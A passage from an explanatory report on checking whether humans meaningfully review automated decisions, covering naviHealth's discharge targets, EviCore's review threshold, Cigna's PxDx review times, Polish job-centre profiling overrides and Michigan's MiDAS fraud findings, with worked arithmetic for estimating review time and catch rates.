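The spokesperson said that missing the target only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. Former coordinators said that it exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one of the three former employees in the November story to give her name, said that naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one on length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal does not show that a coordinator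 could be fired for extra days alone. UnitedHealth said that it does not judge staff solely on their adherence to the forecast, which does not rule out judging them largely on it.

The target applied to coordinators, and STAT reported no equivalent for the medical directors, who alone could refuse care. UnitedHealth's defence relies on this separation between the two roles. The target could still affect the directors' decisions, because a coordinator who stops asking for extensions sends them files that recommend stopping payment. naviHealth also told coordinators to time their progress reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date. Under one training script, if a nurse objected that a patient was unsafe to leave, the coordinator was to mention the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

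In messages from 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that they had recommended longer stays for seriously ill patients but medical directors had cut off payment anyway. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care, when the software predicted they would go home. After complaints that one medical director kept overturning such recommendations, a supervisor told staff that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

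This statement is the closest the series comes to direct evidence of nominal review, but it is second-hand and concerns one doctor. That doctor may have read the nursing home's notes and skipped only the coordinators'. A naviHealth manager said that the company knew of no such complaint and that it trains medical directors to read every document in a case.

### Checking a leaked document

A forged document could ruin an investigation like STAT's, and even a genuine one can mislead. The usual first step is to find a second source who obtained the document separately, because two people who were forwarded the same file can confirm only that it circulated. Metadata, the hidden record of who created a file and when, may help date it. But anyone with the file can alter its metadata, and a photograph of a screen doesn't include the original file's metadata. A newsroom that publishes the original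 file may also expose its source.

Former staff can vouch for a document and explain it. ProPublica saw a Cigna spreadsheet that listed the company's doctors beside a column headed "PxDx", and learned from former Cigna doctors that the figures in the column were denials.

The operator's reply may be the most useful check on an internal document, because a company that explains what the document was for has usually accepted that it is real. naviHealth's replies to STAT left little doubt that the documents were real, but it remained quite unclear how staff used them.

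| What STAT reported | What naviHealth replied | What the reply left open |
|---|---|---|
| A target of less than 1 per cent | It was one of several measures and drew on company-wide data | Whether supervisors punished coordinators for missing it |
| A script for answering nursing homes that objected to a discharge | It was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay | Whether coordinators gave weight to the evidence they got |
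| Rules that sent some groups of patients straight to a medical director | Those cases were complex, and the company relaxed the rules in November 2023 | Whether the doctors nearly always refused them |
| A supervisor's remark that a doctor was not reading everything | The company was not aware of the complaint | What the doctor had read |

Official reports can rely on earlier press reporting. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) draws on the insurers' own documents, but it cites STAT for the performance targets, so it is not an independent source for them.

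The subcommittee obtained a naviHealth presentation from January 2022. Notes beneath a diagram describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient who is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that if the notes suggested that the tool decided admissions, the document was in error. The subcommittee could not establish who had written the notes or for whom. Nobody disputed that the presentation was genuine, but that did not show whether it described what staff did.

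UnitedHealth also sued the Guardian in June 2025 over a story about payments to nursing homes that drew on leaked material. It alleged that the newspaper had relied partly on "intentionally deceptively doctored documents", according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth sues the Guardian, alleging defamation in coverage of nursing home care*. The Guardian responded that its evidence also included public lawsuits, declarations to government agencies and interviews with more than 20 current and former employees, according to Semafor's *UnitedHealthcare lawsuit accuses Guardian of trying to 'capitalize' on CEO's killing*.

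A Delaware judge dismissed the case in July 2026 without prejudice, which generally leaves a company free to refile. Becker's *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* (2026) reports that he found the description of the payments as secret "substantially true" because UnitedHealth acknowledged in its own complaint that it had not publicly disclosed the contract terms. That finding did not depend on the disputed papers, so it does not show that they are authentic.

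### EviCore's adjustable threshold

At naviHealth, people were suspected of deferring to a forecast. An operator can also increase its denials by changing how many files it sends to reviewers, even if they read every file conscientiously.

naviHealth did something like this with fixed rules. Until November 2023 its frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a medical director. The same applied to patients with wounds and to some with dementia. A current employee and a former one said that the doctors almost always refused. naviHealth rejected that description, but also said that it did not know its own denial rates.

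EviCore, which Cigna owns, uses a score to sort prior authorization requests, according to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum. Insurers that cover about 100 million people hire EviCore to handle these requests. Its algorithm can approve a request but cannot refuse one. If it finds problems, the request goes to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

Five former employees said that the algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval and that EviCore can choose the score below which staff must review it. Some insiders called this "the dial". They said EviCore could get more denials by sending reviewers every request that scored below 95 per cent, or fewer by sending only those below 75 per cent.

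Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. With the threshold at 75 per cent, 200 go to reviewers, who refuse 60. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent sends the reviewers another 300. These are stronger, and the reviewers refuse only 30. Denials rise by half, from 60 to 90, although no reviewer has become stricter or been told to refuse anything.

More human review means more denials here because an automatic approval is final, while a person may find a reason to object. A ProPublica reporter told Marketplace's *The algorithm behind health insurance denials* that reviewers look for nuances the algorithm would not necessarily catch. Review is partly meant to do this, so the 30 extra refusals in the example might all be correct. Insurers cite studies that found 20 to 45 per cent of some treatments wasteful or ineffective. Denials also rose when UnitedHealthcare tested a model in 2021, and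 the minutes of an internal committee attributed the rise to evidence that the original reviews had missed.

Former employees made a more damaging claim about EviCore, that it adjusted the threshold when the company was not producing enough savings to impress its clients and eased it when doctors or employers complained about rejections. Under some contracts, EviCore keeps part or all of what it saves. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Such changes affect how likely someone is to look for a reason to refuse a scan, regardless of whether the patient needs it.

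Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams who develop them work separately from reviewers. Both statements could be true even if the threshold is adjustable. The separation might make the threshold easier to adjust, since reviewers would not need to know about the change.

ProPublica relies on the five people's accounts of the dial and published no record of its settings. Five is a respectable number of sources for a specific technical claim, if they did not learn it from one another. Outside figures add little. EviCore's denial rate for cardiac imaging in Vermont's Medicaid programme was almost 15 per cent in one quarter and 6.1 per cent in another, but a change in the mix of requests could explain the difference. A dated list of threshold changes, compared with monthly denial rates, would be much stronger evidence.

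Even if EviCore were shown to have adjusted its algorithm to increase denials, that would not contradict a promise that a doctor reviews every denial. One EviCore doctor told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, which raises the separate question of whether doctors had time to consider the requests.

The Senate subcommittee found a CVS email exchange from January 2022 about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors, and read it as implying that managers would measure success partly by how often the doctors denied requests. By that measure, a referral would look like a mistake whenever the doctor approved the request.

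### Whether the reviewer gave way

Targets and penalties show that staff were under pressure to agree with the machine, but not that a given reviewer gave in. Some of the staff in STAT's material resisted. The coordinators in the 2021 messages had recommended longer stays than the software forecast. Lynch also asked for extensions, though she and other former coordinators said the company turned down most of these requests.

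Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, told STAT that naviHealth's doctors usually had little information about his patients, but that he often persuaded them to approve care. Evidently they could decide differently when someone argued hard enough. The internal figures are also ambiguous. Coordinators met the 1 per cent target early in 2023 but exceeded it in the summer. They may have been resisting the target for their patients' sake, or the totals may have risen because of successful appeals, which added tens of thousands of days to stays that year.

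Proof that a coordinator gave in to a target would have to come from the case itself, such as a message saying she would have kept a patient another week if her own performance figures had been better. Staff recollections are only partial evidence. Lynch described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs at home when his forecast date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Her account describes a manager trying to meet the date, but Lynch also said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so it is poor evidence that the target overrode a valid claim.

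Leaks are selective too, because sources choose what to hand over and have little reason to pass on a memo that makes their employer look careful. The Senate subcommittee's much larger collection includes UnitedHealthcare committee minutes from April 2021 that describe a tool for pointing reviewers to the relevant evidence. According to the minutes, the tool was never a valid ground for approving or denying a case, and it cut six to ten minutes from each review. A leaker could have disclosed either of these facts without the other.

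Some sources have grievances, as Lynch did after losing her job. Their accounts are more credible when they include details that do not help their complaint. Several of the former naviHealth employees who spoke to STAT said that the forecast was useful for understanding patients, and that the problem was how managers applied it after UnitedHealth took over. The December story also used information from someone who still worked at naviHealth.

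The naviHealth messages date from 2021 and the targets from 2022 and 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that families suing UnitedHealth rely on the 1 per cent target. The papers are good evidence of how naviHealth managed its staff in those years, but they cannot establish how the company works in 2026. By the end of 2023 it had withdrawn its rules on nursing-home residents and, according to the current employee, had stopped using the algorithm to screen requests for admission. Since January 2024 Medicare has explicitly required insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances.

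Anonymity makes the accounts harder to assess. Former employees who spoke to STAT feared professional and legal retaliation, and almost everyone ProPublica interviewed about EviCore still worked in the industry. Readers cannot judge the motives of unnamed sources, and a newsroom may have to withhold the details that would prove a document genuine. For example, a page listing one coordinator's goals could identify that coordinator to a manager.

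Publication can also bring more sources forward. According to STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry for *Denied by AI*, its early reporting led to naviHealth whistleblowers, and employee tips produced the final story, about the rules that sent nursing-home residents' requests straight to doctors.

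## Calculating how long each case was reviewed

Outsiders can calculate the average time a reviewer spent on each case by dividing the hours she worked by the number of cases she closed. This helps them check a reviewer's claim that she had no time to read her cases, which may be exaggerated and which her employer will usually dispute. In the best-known example, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

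### How the PxDx list works

The claims were bills for tests and treatments that patients had already received, not requests for prior authorization. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a bill before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives said that a refusal typically went through a nurse and then a doctor, and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to refuse them.

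In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to look for savings. He said that his group had already built a system at UnitedHealthcare that let doctors deny claims in bulk. At Cigna his team listed tests and procedures alongside the illnesses for which the company would accept them. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to former employees and Cigna's own documents, a claim passes through it like this:

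1. The patient's doctor sends a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the test on the list. If Cigna accepts that diagnosis for that test, it pays the bill automatically.
3. If the codes do not match, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs electronically for a whole batch of these claims, and each patient gets a letter with that doctor's name on it.

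Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, got one of these letters in early 2022. He had pain in his bones, and a blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary".

Cigna used to pay for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which doctors use to look for nerve damage, without opening a file. In a 2014 company presentation, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna then added the test. Once the reporters knew the system's internal name, they could search for it, and they found a confidential slide deck about savings from PxDx on the open internet, where an employee had apparently posted it, according to the Hillman Foundation's *The Capitol Forum,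 ProPublica win April Sidney for Exposing Cigna's Policy*.

### What the scorecard recorded

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet that recorded how fast they cleared PxDx cases. In the first two months of 2022, one doctor had 121,000 cases in the PxDx column, another had more than 80,000 and a third had more than 63,000. Together they had at least 264,000, which would be most of the 300,000 denials. The doctor with the highest total had signed van Terheyden's letter and refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

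The calculation relies on the former Cigna doctors' explanation that this column counted only denials. If it had also included the claims that the system paid, dividing by it would have made the reviews look far too short. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." Muney said that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

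### Three estimates of the review time

The reporting allows three separate estimates, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

| Estimate | Arithmetic | Result per claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Cigna's records | 300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours | 1.2 seconds | Cigna measured the time sensibly |
| Capacity of one doctor | 160 hours = 576,000 seconds; 576,000 ÷ 60,000 claims | At most 9.6 seconds | The count is roughly right, and she worked about 160 hours |
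| A former doctor's description | 10 seconds ÷ 50 claims | 0.2 seconds | The doctor remembered correctly, and the batch was typical |

The 1.2 seconds came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but ProPublica did not explain how Cigna calculated it. The 100 hours are the total for all the doctors over two months. The former doctor's estimate would reduce that to less than 17 hours. At 1.2 seconds a claim, a batch of 50 takes a minute, six times as long as the doctor estimated. The doctor may have left out the time to load each batch, or may have been speaking loosely.

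The capacity figure is the least dramatic but the hardest to dispute. It assumes that the doctor spent every minute of a full-time month on PxDx claims, with no meetings, breaks or other cases, so any other work she did makes the true figure lower. The figure doesn't depend on her actual habits or on the accuracy of Cigna's timing.

Cigna could still dispute her hours or the count. But even if she had worked day and night through a 31-day month, she would have had less than 45 seconds for each claim. A doctor who spent four minutes on each claim could review 2,400 in 160 hours, so the spreadsheet's total for her would have to be 25 times too high for her to have worked at that pace. Cigna later said that the reporters' copy of a dashboard for the same two months was inaccurate, but it would not say what was wrong with it. Perhaps other people signed claims in her name. That would allow more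 time for each claim, but it would also mean that letters such as van Terheyden's named the wrong doctor.

### The general formula

Anyone who can find out an operator's staffing and caseload can do the capacity calculation:

*longest possible average review time = reviewers × hours each ÷ cases*

Suppose a benefits agency says that an officer checks every recommendation to stop a payment. A records request shows that 10 officers do this work and that the software made 45,000 recommendations last month. If each officer worked 150 hours, together they had 1,500 hours, or 90,000 minutes, which is two minutes per recommendation. If they also spent half their time answering the phone, they had one minute for each. An outsider who doesn't know how the officers divide their time should assume that they did nothing else, because this favours the agency.

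A calculated review time means little until someone compares it with the time it takes to open and read a file. A claimant who has obtained her own file can time herself reading the pages on which the decision depends, although an experienced officer would be quicker. The operator's own standards are a better benchmark. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) describe Cigna dashboards from January and February 2022 that gave each type of task a "handle time". This was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a decision about a hospital discharge. An EviCore doctor described a minimum of 15 decisions an hour, which also works out at four minutes each.

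A disputed blood test probably takes less than four minutes to review. But even if a doctor needs only 30 seconds to open the patient's record and look for a reason to test vitamin D, the 9.6 seconds available is less than a third of that.

The formula can also be used to calculate how many reviewers the promise would require. Giving four minutes to each of 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or full-time work for about 63 doctors over two months. Cigna shared its dashboard with more than 70 doctors, who also had to decide prior authorizations and other cases. Muney told the reporters that reviewing each refusal manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

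### What can mislead

A low average does not rule out a few long reviews, but it limits how many there could have been. The share of cases that received at least a given amount of time cannot exceed the average divided by that amount. The doctor with 60,000 claims averaged 9.6 seconds each, so she could have spent four minutes (240 seconds) or more on at most 4 per cent of them. That is 2,400 claims, and reviewing them for four minutes each would have left no time for the others. With Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds, the limit is half of 1 per cent.

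This bound is strong evidence about the system but weaker evidence about any one patient. Van Terheyden could not have proved from the capacity figure that his claim was outside the 4 per cent. The odds were at least 24 to 1 that it was, unless something had singled it out for attention, but to prove it he would have needed a log for his own claim.

Earlier work by other staff can also make a short review reasonable. If a nurse spends half an hour on a file and writes a good summary, a doctor may need only a few minutes on the case. The calculation should therefore include the time of everyone who worked on the file. Cigna's ordinary process included a nurse, but Muney's remark covers nurses as well as doctors, so by his account nobody had read the files for the medical directors who signed PxDx denials.

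The best defence of very short reviews is that the cases were identical. Suppose 50 people send bills for a chemical peel, all with a diagnosis for which the plan never covers one. A doctor could reasonably make one decision and apply it 50 times, because the careful thought would have gone into writing the list of covered diagnoses, and opening the 50 files would change nothing. Batch approval may be harmless for claims like these. Batch approval also came up outside insurance, in the NSW Ombudsman's inquiry into Revenue NSW, an Australian state agency.

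This defence is weaker for PxDx because Cigna refused the claims as medically unnecessary, which can depend on the patient. Two former doctors said that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. If reviewers see only a few codes, many claims will look identical to them, whatever their files contain. To find out whether the claims really were identical, someone would have to read the records for a sample from the batches.

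Reading the record does not guarantee a good decision either. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency. That doctor, or someone working for him, had evidently looked at the records, but van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer later found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid for it.

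Finally, logs may record clicks. If the clock starts when a doctor selects a batch and stops when she submits it, it misses any time she spent looking through the list beforehand. Cigna's 1.2 seconds might also be one of the standard handle times on the company's dashboards rather than a measurement, although the reporters do not say so. Cigna says that a handle time is the average time its doctors took to reach a decision, but Debby Day, a former medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong that it was the most time a doctor was supposed to spend. Neither meaning would help Cigna much. These doubts do not affect the capacity calculation, because it does not rely on the company's timing.

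### Cigna's reply

Before publication, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". When the reporters asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said that description was "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give more detail.

After publication, Cigna complained that the article had described refusals to pay as denials of care, said that doctors had incentives to refuse, created the impression that denials saved Cigna billions for its own profit, and implied that every claim went through PxDx. ProPublica answered that the article did not say the first two things and had stated that not all claims went through the system. The figure of billions came from Muney. None of the complaints concerned the number of denials or the time doctors spent on them.

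In a longer account published later, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the company pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims.

These percentages are consistent with the reporters' count. If 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months. If they were also less than 1 per cent of all claims, Cigna received more than 30 million in that time, or at least 10 a year for each of the 18 million people it covered, which is plausible. The percentages are evidence that PxDx did not refuse most of the claims it checked, but they do not show how doctors handled the claims it marked for refusal.

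In a press release, Cigna (2023) also described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)" that matches codes. Cigna (2025) again denied that it was an algorithm in its answer to one of the class actions over PxDx. The company seems to be right about artificial intelligence, since nobody has reported that PxDx learns from data or makes predictions. But an algorithm is just a set of steps that a computer follows, and PxDx follows such steps when it looks up a pair of codes on a list and pays or flags the claim.

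What the software is called doesn't affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim. If anything, human review matters more when the software is simple, because a program that compares two codes cannot take into account a patient's bone pain. In the same court answer, Cigna admitted that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, and that it refused to pay for services to two of the plaintiffs, including drug tests, after PxDx reviews. In its public statements, Cigna puts more emphasis on paying doctors quickly.

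Cigna says that "medical directors review the claims where codes don't match". It presents this review as an advantage of PxDx over Medicare's process, which it says refuses mismatched claims administratively and gives doctors no chance to discuss the decision with a colleague. ProPublica says that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna does not say what its doctors look at or how long they take, and the capacity figure implies that the busiest doctor has less than 10 seconds per claim.

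In a motion to dismiss the same lawsuit, Cigna (2024) cited Muney's explanation that the system was meant to prevent unneeded or harmful care, and argued that PxDx "simply checks" whether a member's plan covers a treatment. If Muney is reliable on the purpose of the system he helped design, his statement that no doctor or nurse reviews the claims deserves weight too. His account could still be out of date, since the work he described began more than a decade earlier. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs have since asked the court to let them represent 3 million people.

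Cigna is right that PxDx does not stop anyone from getting treatment, because the review happens afterwards, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for what it refuses to pay. But Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told PBS News Hour's *How algorithms are used to deny health insurance claims* (2023) that patients often sign a form accepting responsibility for the cost, so the bill may reach them anyway. Cigna also says that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and be paid automatically, which implies that some refusals result from coding mistakes that a reviewer who opened the record might have noticed. Few patients challenge a refusal, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent would appeal.

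According to the statement that PBS quoted, automating simple claims gives medical directors more time for complex reviews. That is a sensible use of doctors, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that they review every mismatched claim with any care.

### Debby Day's four minutes

Day, who worked at Cigna for more than 16 years until she retired in 2022, said the complex reviews had their own time limits. She decided prior authorizations and other requests that nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about. The review time for these cases was short but not impossibly short.

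Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a dashboard comparing their output. One column showed a percentage, but Cigna would not say how it was calculated. Rucker and Armstrong worked out their own formula, which multiplied the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, added up the results and divided the total by the hours the doctor had worked. It exactly reproduced the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors, and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the formula might be inaccurate but did not elaborate. A match that close across dozens of doctors is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

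In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required her to score at least 70 per cent, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. A doctor who worked 150 hours in a month and handled only prior authorizations, credited at four minutes each, would have to decide 1,575 of them to score 70 per cent. That would leave an average of about 5 minutes and 40 seconds for each. At 100 per cent she would have exactly four minutes, and some doctors scored higher than that.

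These figures do not show that the doctors failed to weigh their cases. A doctor with a good summary from a nurse could decide a simple request in four minutes. Colleagues complained to Day that they could not do the work properly in that time, but the arithmetic cannot confirm this judgement about quality. Day took longer than the dashboard allowed, so careful review was still possible, though risky for her.

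Other evidence is needed to show what the doctors did in their four minutes. Day and another former medical director said that staff used the phrase "click and close" for decisions in which a doctor pasted in the nurse's wording for a denial and moved on. Cigna said that it was unaware of the phrase, would not tolerate the behaviour and did not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and perhaps a phone call. The other former director said that denying was much faster, because the nurses had already supplied the wording. Separate average review times for approvals and denials would do much to settle this disagreement, and Cigna presumably has them.

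Day's own cases show what a hurried doctor could miss. She said that nurses' errors had become more common after Cigna moved much of their work to the Philippines. In one file a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, which would almost certainly have led Cigna to refuse an epilepsy evaluation. Another nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck for a patient who had injured a hip. A doctor who relied on the nurses' summaries would probably have repeated these mistakes. They also weaken the argument that nurses' preparation justifies a short review, at least where that preparation was poor.

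Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose view did not represent the work of its other medical directors. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and not to evaluate doctors, though it later added that managers might use the figure as "one data point" when a doctor differed greatly from her peers. But Day's manager wrote in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one factor in deciding pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies tying pay to denials or handle times.

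Day kept asking her managers how they measured the quality of decisions. She said she and other doctors had also asked how often appeals overturned those decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

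## Statistical tests of whether reviewers changed outcomes

Day was asking her managers for a reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that appeals overturn. Like the override rate, it lets outsiders judge review by its results, without knowing what reviewers read or how long they took. But interpreting either rate requires knowing how often the software was wrong, and operators seldom publish that.

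### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", based on 24 questions. The software answered eight from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other answers from fixed lists. Each answer carried up to eight points, and the total determined the profile, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most training and employment schemes. They had no right of appeal. Officially the tool only gave advice and the counsellor could reject its result, so the counsellor was the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

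Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights group, drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people for its report on the tool. It also asked the labour ministry for the scoring rules under freedom of information law. The ministry refused, but Panoptykon won access to the rules in court in April 2016.

The override figure comes from the ministry's data, because the software recorded every change a counsellor made. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, a sociologist who had also co-written Panoptykon's report, and Zieleńska report that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. About half of the counsellors had used the option at least once, so most probably knew it existed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms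 mislead?"), found that staff in almost a third of job centres did not change a single profile in the tool's first six months. They suspect that changes became more common in later years, and a later count put the share below 4 per cent.

Researchers repeatedly give two kinds of reason for the low figure. The first is that disagreeing with the software takes extra work and invites scrutiny. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Officials who reject a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool face a similar burden.

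The second reason is lack of time. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed a counsellor would have had trouble finishing the questionnaire, let alone deciding whether the result suited the person. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that earlier work on why people defer to software concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected conditions such as time pressure.

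### The ceiling on the catch rate

A low override rate is compatible with careful review of an excellent tool, but it does limit what share of the tool's mistakes counsellors could have corrected. That share is the catch rate:

*catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ the system's error rate*

A reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation only by changing it, so the number of errors fixed cannot exceed the number of changes. It will be lower if some of the changes are mistaken.

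Take 10,000 profiles and round the Polish override rate to 0.6 per cent, which gives 60 changes. If the tool was wrong in 10 per cent of cases, it produced 1,000 wrong profiles, and counsellors corrected at most 60 of them, or 6 per cent. The 10 per cent is an assumption for the sake of the example. The ceiling changes a great deal with the error rate:

| Assumed error rate | Wrong profiles in 10,000 | Highest possible catch rate |
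|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 60 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 60% |
| 5% | 500 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2% |

An outsider can also start from the share of errors that reviewers are supposed to catch, work out the tool's implied error rate, and ask the operator to defend it. To claim that its counsellors caught at least 80 per cent of the tool's errors, the ministry would have had to accept that the tool was wrong in no more than 0.75 per cent of cases. Few operators would want to defend that figure, and one that does ought to have a validation study.

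The way the tool was built makes it hard to believe that it was so accurate. Once they had the ministry's documents, Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology, and that they had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch, although GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) attributes the 44 per cent to staff rather than to offices. If staff thought the tool useless, confidence in it probably does not explain why they accepted 99.4 per cent of its results. Some may have meant, though, that the profiles were accurate but did not help anyone find work.

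To measure the error rate instead of assuming it, somebody has to redo a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. The sample need not be large. If experienced counsellors reassess 200 people and find 20 wrong profiles, the true error rate, allowing for chance, is probably between 7 and 15 per cent. With an override rate of 0.6 per cent, the ceiling on the catch rate is then between 4 and 9 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the original counsellors missed more than nine errors in ten.

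The harder problem in Poland would have been agreeing on what counts as a wrong profile. A refusal of unemployment benefit can be checked against a written rule, but the law did not define who belonged in which profile, and the profiles were supposed to reflect a person's "employment potential". An auditor could test whether a counsellor who had an hour for the case would have chosen the same profile, or whether people in the third profile struggled most to find work. The two tests might produce quite different error rates, and the ministry could dispute either.

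### Judgement that the override count misses

Polish counsellors strongly influenced the result before the software produced it. One question was why the person found it difficult to take up work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. When a homeless person gave homelessness as the reason, some counsellors ticked the nearest substitute. One told the researchers that she chose "too much competition" if she thought the main obstacle was the lack of an address. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile regardless of the score.

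A counsellor who picks answers that will produce the profile she wants doesn't have to override the software or justify herself, and the official count would record her as agreeing with it. The override rate of 0.58 per cent therefore understates how far staff shaped the outcomes, though this doesn't show that they weighed the cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some questions and filled in what they assumed to be true. That kind of influence involves little consideration and can make the result worse.

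The count also omits the direction of the changes. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. It presented the override partly as a way to stop unemployed people from outsmarting the tool. Some of the 0.58 per cent may therefore be people whom a counsellor moved to a worse profile because she did not believe them. Anyone who requests override counts should ask for changes for and against the claimant separately.

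A survey gives more direct evidence of what counsellors did when they disagreed with a result. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and her colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 job centres, asking how often they corrected a result that seemed wrong.

| Response | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Mostly corrected it | 40% |
| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
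| Mostly did not correct it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

By their own account, a third of counsellors usually or always let results stand that they believed were wrong, so at least in those cases the review was in name only. The true share may well be higher, because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys.

The survey also suggests that giving way only partly explains why counsellors changed so few profiles. If "mostly" means three times in four, these counsellors corrected nearly 60 per cent of the results they doubted. If counsellors corrected the same share in 2014, when they changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, they doubted only about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the figures are five years apart and the survey gives equal weight to counsellors with few cases and those with many. Still, fear of supervisors cannot explain a rate that low if most staff acted on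 their doubts. Either they had very few doubts because the tool suited them, or five minutes was too short to form any.

### Michigan's two kinds of fraud finding

Michigan is one of the few places where an operator later determined how often its system had been wrong. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to identify claimants who had supposedly committed fraud and to impose penalties. In some cases the computer made the finding alone, and in others it started the case and then passed it to an investigator.

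The best-known figure comes from an early, partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93 per cent of the cases the state had checked. These were 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The agency then checked the rest. Its final results, from August 2017, are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

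| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The fair comparison is between 85 and 44 per cent, since both come from the completed review. The 93 per cent figure covers only the first batch of cases.

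The table alone doesn't establish whether investigators roughly halved the error rate, as they appear to have done, because it leaves out every case they dismissed. A dismissed case never became a fraud finding. Investigators could have been very good at throwing out bad cases or have thrown out none.

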